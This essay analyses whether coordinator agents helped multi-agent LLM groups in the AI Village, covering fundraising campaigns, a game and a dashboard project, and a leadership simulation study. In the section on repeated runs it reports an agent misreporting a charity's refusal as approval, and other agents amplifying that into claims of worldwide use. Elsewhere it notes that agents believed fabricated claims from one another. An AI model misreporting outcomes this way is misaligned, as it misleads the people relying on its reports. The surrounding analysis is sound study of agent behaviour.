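Tekofsky lists having only one copy of each model among the Village's main limitations. All the evidence about how Opus 4.7 behaves comes from one agent with one set of notes. If that agent directs others, the cause could be the model or something that happened to it early on. For example, an agent might assign a few tasks in its first week, get good results and record them in its notes. Reading those notes the next day would make it more likely to assign tasks again. A second copy whose first requests went unanswered might never pick up the habit. Recording the first agent for another year would not separate the two causes, because there would still be no copy of the same model with a different history to compare it with.

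Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 worked in the Village's #rest at the same time, and AI Digest gives them net rates of +0.3 and −0.2 for directing others. If the model alone determined this behavior, the two rates should have been similar. The copies had different memories, but the second also ran in a setup built on Claude Code and arrived about two months later, when others had already settled into their roles. Binksmith judged the two about equally competent, so skill probably does not explain the gap.

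Researchers could use existing records to separate the effects of goals more precisely. AI Digest's dataset lists about 45 goals with their start and end times, so they could classify the chat messages and calculate how often each agent directed others during each goal. That would show how much an agent's directing varies across goals, but not what a fresh copy of the agent would do.

### What the agents predicted about themselves

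On the onboarding worksheet, agents place themselves between leading and following on a scale from 1 to 10. AI Digest does not give the scores as numbers or compare them with the delegation counts, but the written answers and quiz results allow a rougher comparison.

The models' self-descriptions and personality scores were not very reliable predictors of how they behaved. AI Digest quotes Kimi K2.6 warning that anyone who wants an agent that just agrees should look elsewhere, yet Kimi agreed to 89% of the 148 requests it received and was the most directed agent in #best. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that it would spend a free day trying to organise a speed-chess tournament for the others, but according to AI Digest it made 53 requests in 1,045 hours and agreed to 98% of the 175 it received. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored in the 83rd percentile for agreeableness on the same personality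 test, but Opus 5 turned down about a third of requests while Fable 5.1 agreed to 90%, though it received only ten. Fable 5.1's description of its role in a group was more accurate. It said it asks what the others would expect to see if they were wrong, then checks. In November it checked claims in other agents' reflections on their goals and built a corrections ledger of about 110 rows.

AI Digest labels the worksheets as first-day worksheets, but those of o3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and the two older Gemini models in these comparisons (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) all date from the evening of Saturday, 5 September 2026, nine months after o3 left. Staff probably had fresh copies of the older models fill them in. If so, the answers describe the models without their Village memories, and a mismatch with the counts could mean either that the model described itself inaccurately or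 that its time in the Village changed it.

### What repeated runs would show

Staff could use side villages to test the four explanations directly. They could start with four models, empty memories and one shared goal, and run the same week several times. If each agent is equally likely to end up coordinating, whatever its model, the chance that the same agent does so in five runs out of five is 4 × (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 256. That result would be strong evidence of disposition, at least for that goal and that group. If a different agent took over each time, chance events such as who spoke first would be the better explanation.

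Further runs could change one thing at a time:

1. Replacing one of the four models would test the effect of company.
2. Setting a competition or separate tasks would test the effect of the goal.
3. Giving a fresh copy the notes of a long-serving agent would test the effect of memory.

The cost need not be high. Binksmith put the Village's computing and infrastructure at about $10,000 a month in June 2026, when about 15 agents ran for four hours each weekday. That is roughly $8 per agent per hour. At that rate, running four agents for five 20-hour weeks would cost about $3,200.

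Several runs are necessary because small accidents can have large effects. During the poverty project, a charity politely declined to use the agents' benefits screener. *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests* recounts how one agent wrote in its summary that the charity had reviewed the tool and thanked them. Other agents repeated this in emails, and after about twenty emails they were claiming that the tool was in use around the world. If the first agent had summarised the reply correctly, the same models might have had a very different week.

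Runs with empty memories would also leave out whatever depends on a long shared past. When Tekofsky asked agents in a side village to surprise each other, they soon resorted to building random number generators. Agents in the main Village got the same goal in June 2026, and they wrote portraits of each other as animals and hid a riddle among Opus 4.5's hundreds of thousands of text fragments. These agents were newer models, which may explain some of the difference, but they also had more than a year of Village history to draw on.

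## Whether having a coordinator improved the results

A group of agents can be well organised and still achieve little. In September 2025 the agents spent two weeks on an experiment about how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. According to AI Digest, they collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, then discovered that they had never set up the conditions they meant to compare. In the poverty project a month later, the group followed Gemini 2.5 Pro's order to email charities within a day. AI Digest reports that none of the more than 50 organisations replied, while Kozobarich mentions one reply, a polite and probably automated refusal.

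The best test of a coordinator would be to give the same group the same goal several times, with and without one. Nobody has published such a test for the Village, but a few weaker comparisons exist.

### Single agents and replays without a chat

Staff have run "a few experiments" in which one agent pursued a Village goal alone. Tekofsky reports that these agents were typically about as effective as the whole Village. She does not say how many runs there were, which goals and models they used, or how staff judged effectiveness, so this is more an informed impression than a measurement.

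If the comparison between the group and a single agent is right, the other agents' work added almost nothing overall. They duplicated tasks, waited for each other's files and sometimes believed claims that other agents had made up, which roughly cancelled out the extra labour. A coordinator might have reduced the duplication or added to the waiting, depending on how good it was. The comparison cannot show whether a coordinator helped or hurt, because a group with a coordinator could do better than one without and still only match a single agent.

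More controlled research also suggests that teams often add less than they seem to. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same and varied only the models' capability and how the agents were organised. As the title indicates, stronger models can reach a point where working together no longer helps. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes research that attributes most of the apparent advantage of teams to their larger computing budgets, with some exceptions. Four Village agents use roughly four times as much computing as one, so a team of four that only matches a single agent has done poorly.

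Some projects are too large for a group without structure. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a week-long project in which the software company Cursor had agents build a web browser. The agents began as equals, but only two or three were working effectively until the project was reorganised into a hierarchy. The browser could display real websites but was far from finished. Few Village goals have involved this much work that agents could do in parallel.

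Staff also replayed the August 2025 games contest without letting the agents share information in the chat. Tekofsky reports that each agent then stayed with the first game it found. In the original contest, agents that copied others' choices got higher totals than they would have alone. She does not give the number of replays.

In *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, Binksmith gives an example where copying another agent helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried chess, solitaire, sudoku and Minesweeper before following Claude Opus 4 to the number puzzle 2048. Its best score there was 3,076, compared with Opus 4's 3,036. But Grok 4 copied GPT-5 and switched to Minesweeper, which GPT-5 played all week without coming close to winning. By Binksmith's count, none of the seven agents won a game.

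The replays are evidence that sharing information helps, which does not require a coordinator. Nobody told Sonnet to play 2048. GPT-5 spent a day and a half of its five days on a shared scoreboard, the closest thing to organising in that contest, and the scoreboard never held much data.

### The Global Data Mosaic

The Global Data Mosaic of August 2025 is the clearest case of agents working together to produce an unworkable plan. Staff had told the agents they would soon be able to ask people to do things in the physical world, and suggested they think of uses for this.

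Accounts differ on who proposed what. According to Kozobarich, Claude Opus 4 first proposed a worldwide artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to a scavenger hunt. AI Digest credits the scavenger hunt to o3 and a time capsule to Opus 4, and says the group settled on a "One Photo Challenge", in which each person would send one photo in response to a prompt. Both accounts include an early version that a volunteer could have completed in a few minutes.

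The agents then praised each other's ideas as "brilliant" and "highly creative" and kept adding to them. Kozobarich says this took about five minutes. The plan grew to include buried time capsules, a story passed between continents, environmental readings, surveys of public infrastructure, QR codes at every location, difficulty levels based on local turnout, a relay across 24 time zones and a zoomable collage of the world. o3 started a flowchart of how data and media would move through the system, with three datasets, automatic location codes, an analytics dashboard and a backup route by email.

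Each addition made sense given the ones before it. A worldwide hunt needs locations, and locations need some data attached to them. Somebody has to be able to read that data, which suggests a dashboard, and people whose submissions fail need another way to send them. An agent that checked only whether the next piece fitted the plan would have approved every one, even though each made the whole plan more likely to fail. If a plan has eight parts that must all work, and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸).

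Kozobarich compares this with an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy. They added more procedure after warning each other about getting bogged down in it.

The Mosaic failed at its first practical step because only o3 could open the form. AI Digest counts two full days lost to this problem. Meanwhile, the other agents built dashboards and processing code that all needed data from the form, so their efficient cooperation made o3's mistake more damaging.

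On the second of those days, Gemini tried the new way of asking people for help. It asked someone to photograph their surroundings and received a picture of a garden with yellow, pink and white flowers. The request closely resembled the One Photo Challenge, and it needed no form, dashboard or flowchart. The agents had announced a launch for 20 August, but on the 18th staff told them to move on to the games contest.

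o3 was a coordinator in this project, since its form set the terms for everyone else's work, but it added to the plan instead of limiting it. A coordinator that insisted on testing one form with one volunteer before anyone built a dashboard might have saved the project. Such an agent would have needed to turn down its colleagues' suggestions, which none of them did after Gemini's early attempt to scale things back.

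### Two products made under a leader

DeepSeek-V3.2, the leader the agents elected in January 2026, chose an interactive fiction game as their project. The first version had syntax errors, duplicate scenes, missing content and broken links. AI Digest describes three days of repairs, in four rounds:

1. The first hotfix restored a missing scene but created links that led nowhere.
2. The second repaired those links but broke the endings, because it marked them as scenes with a continuation.
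3. The third repaired the endings but included backup files and the project's editing history.
4. The fourth removed the extra files, and all the testers approved it.

The agents tested each version carefully, but they kept missing faults. Several reported no broken links, and then the next tester found serious errors. They were also passing copies between separate computers, and Claude Opus 4.5 had to rewrite six scenes because the backups did not contain the text. These problems came from the editing and testing, which DeepSeek's election did little to change. The agents finally released the game as a public Google Drive link, and AI Digest does not mention anyone playing it. Their second project for DeepSeek, a knowledge base of 40 entries, never left DeepSeek's computer that week.

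Village Pulse, the dashboard that Fine-Tuned Leader ordered in June 2026, was much better software. According to AI Digest, the leader announced it at 17:04 on the Monday and reported a working version at 17:21. That version had fetched 84 events from the Village's records and identified 21 agents. By that Friday it was passing 392 automated tests, which together ran every statement in the code and all 896 branches (the alternative paths the code can take).

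Full coverage means only that the tests ran all the code. The statistics could still be wrong, the tests could check the wrong things, and there might be no demand for the dashboard. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 100% branch coverage by deleting a check that the program could never have triggered, which was sensible tidying but made no difference to users.

The project took 20 hours over five days, according to AI Village, so the agents had a working dashboard after less than 2% of that time. They spent the rest on corrections and additions such as trend charts, data exports and a display of the busiest weekday. Neither account mentions a user outside the team. Agents in #rest were the obvious audience, but DeepSeek used its own scripts that week to track how much Claude Opus 4.5 was writing.

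The difference in quality between the two products may have had causes other than Fine-Tuned Leader. Its four followers included newer models than those in DeepSeek's group, and they worked in one code repository with automatic tests. They also continued peer reviews and extra testing while the leader was out of credits, so at least some of the checking did not depend on its orders.

The leader probably helped most by immediately choosing a feasible project and dividing it into parts. After the first afternoon, it might have been more useful to stop, or to ask somebody what they would use the dashboard for.

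### The two charity campaigns

Donations are a better measure of results than tests or code changes, because someone outside the group has to decide to give. The agents raised $1,984 in 2025. In April 2026, newer models ran a campaign for Doctors Without Borders and raised $510 from 17 donors, about 26% of the earlier total. Tekofsky says staff aimed to give the newer models a similar number of hours.

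The 2026 agents were more capable than the earlier ones and produced far more material, but they raised only about a quarter as much money. AI Digest lists a 29-page campaign site, two videos, a trivia game, a game about delivering medical supplies, guides to getting employers to match donations and a poem that would unlock at $500.

The number of donors may not have fallen much. In a memory note from 23 April 2025, reproduced by AI Digest, an agent recorded 19 supporters and about $1,700 in donations, an average of nearly $90, compared with $30 in 2026. The first campaign ran for another two weeks after that note, so it probably ended with more than 19 donors, and a few large gifts could have raised its average. But smaller gifts seem to explain much of the gap between the two campaigns' totals.

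In 2026 the agents could not freely approach strangers. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, Gemini 3.1 Pro described a strict rule against unsolicited outreach to humans. Partway through the campaign, staff added a tool for requesting exceptions, but a bug lost the first day's requests. According to Binksmith, staff approve a message only if it offers substantial value to the recipient, a hard standard for a fundraising appeal to meet.

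The agents could contact other AIs without approval, and Tekofsky says they directed most of their promotion at these AIs. On one blogging platform for agents, a Claude Opus model had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The approval rule may have pushed the agents towards an audience with no money, although Tekofsky attributes their focus on AIs to habit, since they had spent the previous week talking to outside agents. She also says that the main source of donations in 2025 was people who were already watching. If so, the agents could have raised much of the 2025 total without approaching strangers, and the rule explains only part of the fall in donations.

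Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were excited to follow the second campaign, partly because viewers could no longer join in the chat. Messages sent with the 2025 donations support this, such as "Good work, agents!" and "Good job Claude!", which sound like comments from an audience. The agents had also lost a source of advice. In 2026, a supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it could not do, pointed out cut-off links and a misleading thank-you generator, and suggested making a game. In 2025, anyone watching could have given such advice in the chat.

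The time the 2026 agents spent on verification cannot account for a fall of three quarters unless they wasted much more time than the 2025 agents did. Kozobarich reports that the 2026 agents worried that people would not trust a campaign run by AIs, and put more effort into proving that the donations were safe than into reaching donors. But the 2025 agents also wasted a lot of time. Tekofsky describes them writing so many documents and progress trackers that staff had to urge them to do something else.

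A mistaken target probably mattered even less. For the first part of the campaign, the agents believed the 2025 total was $232, a figure they had seen on one fundraising page. They had already raised $300 when staff corrected them. If complacency had been holding them back, donations should have picked up once the agents knew they had to beat $1,984, but they raised only another $210.

The loss of an audience is therefore the best-supported explanation, along with the fading novelty of AI fundraisers, which is hard to separate from it. Both would also help explain smaller gifts. One agent did most of the work in 2025, while several divided it in 2026. But the charity, models and audience also changed, so it is impossible to tell from the totals whether having one central agent helped.

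### A simulation with elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of controlled comparison that the Village lacks. In 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders scored 55.4% higher on social welfare than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer.

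The agents shared a resource that regrows, like the fish in a lake. Social welfare was the total amount that the group harvested. Most groups had eight agents, some had 20, and a simulation lasted up to six cycles. In groups with elections, each cycle went as follows:

1. Four candidates each wrote a policy for managing the resource.
2. The other agents voted, and the candidate with the most votes became leader.
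3. Every agent privately decided how much to take.
4. The leader saw what each agent had taken and reported to the group, truthfully or not. The agents then discussed what to do.
5. The agents reflected on the discussion, and the remaining stock multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a fixed maximum.

The simulation ended early if the stock fell too low. The most that each agent could take while still letting the stock recover fully was

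ψ = (*S*ρ − *M*) / (*k*ρ)

where *S* is the current stock, *M* the maximum, *k* the number of agents and ρ the growth factor. With a full stock of 100 units, eight agents and average growth of 2, this is (200 − 100) / 16, or 6.25 units each. An agent gains by taking more, but if they all do, the resource collapses. In the simulations with 20 agents running on GPT-4.1 and no leader, every group took all 100 units in the first cycle.

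The researchers used prompts to give the candidates personalities. Altruistic candidates put the group's reward above their own, prosocial ones aimed for a good result for the group, individualistic ones looked after themselves, and competitive ones also tried to keep the others' rewards down. In separate simulations, one such agent led throughout, without an election. The table shows the results for eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

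| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived | Equality (1 = equal shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected leaders, average | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Fixed leaders, average | 167 | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Fixed prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Fixed altruistic leader | 182 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Fixed individualistic leader | 165 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Fixed competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

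An unelected prosocial leader produced the best result. Across all the simulations, elected leaders did 16.7% better than fixed ones, but here that advantage exists only because the competitive leader lowers the fixed leaders' average. Excluding that leader raises the average to 189, above the elected groups' 179. Elections helped mainly by letting voters avoid a bad leader, and competitive candidates often got no votes.

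Part of the gain over leaderless groups may come from the agents' personalities rather than the leadership. Leaderless groups had eight neutral agents, while elected groups had four neutral agents and four candidates, some of whom were instructed to be generous. The generous candidates took less for themselves even when they lost. Personality cannot explain the whole gain, because groups with one prosocial leader and seven neutral agents did best. Having everyone hear a sensible policy before harvesting probably made a real difference.

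The result is unlikely to carry over directly to the Village. In the simulation, each agent only had to choose a number, and a leader could solve most of the problem by persuading the others to choose a lower one. Village agents mostly failed for reasons that restraint does not fix, such as bad links, missing files and false beliefs. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did well under good leaders in the simulation, but in the Village one kept putting itself to sleep and the other flooded the chat with status reports.

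Leaders in the simulation also got their position by publishing a policy, and the group could see after every cycle whether the resource had survived. A self-appointed coordinator in the Village does not have to win a vote, and the agents may work for weeks without a reliable sign of whether its plan is good.

Faulkner and colleagues advise repeating the study with any new model before relying on the results. They also didn't test a single agent, the setup that did so well in the Village staff's informal tests. An agent in sole charge of the resource would have no competitors, so it would have no reason to overharvest and no need for a leader.
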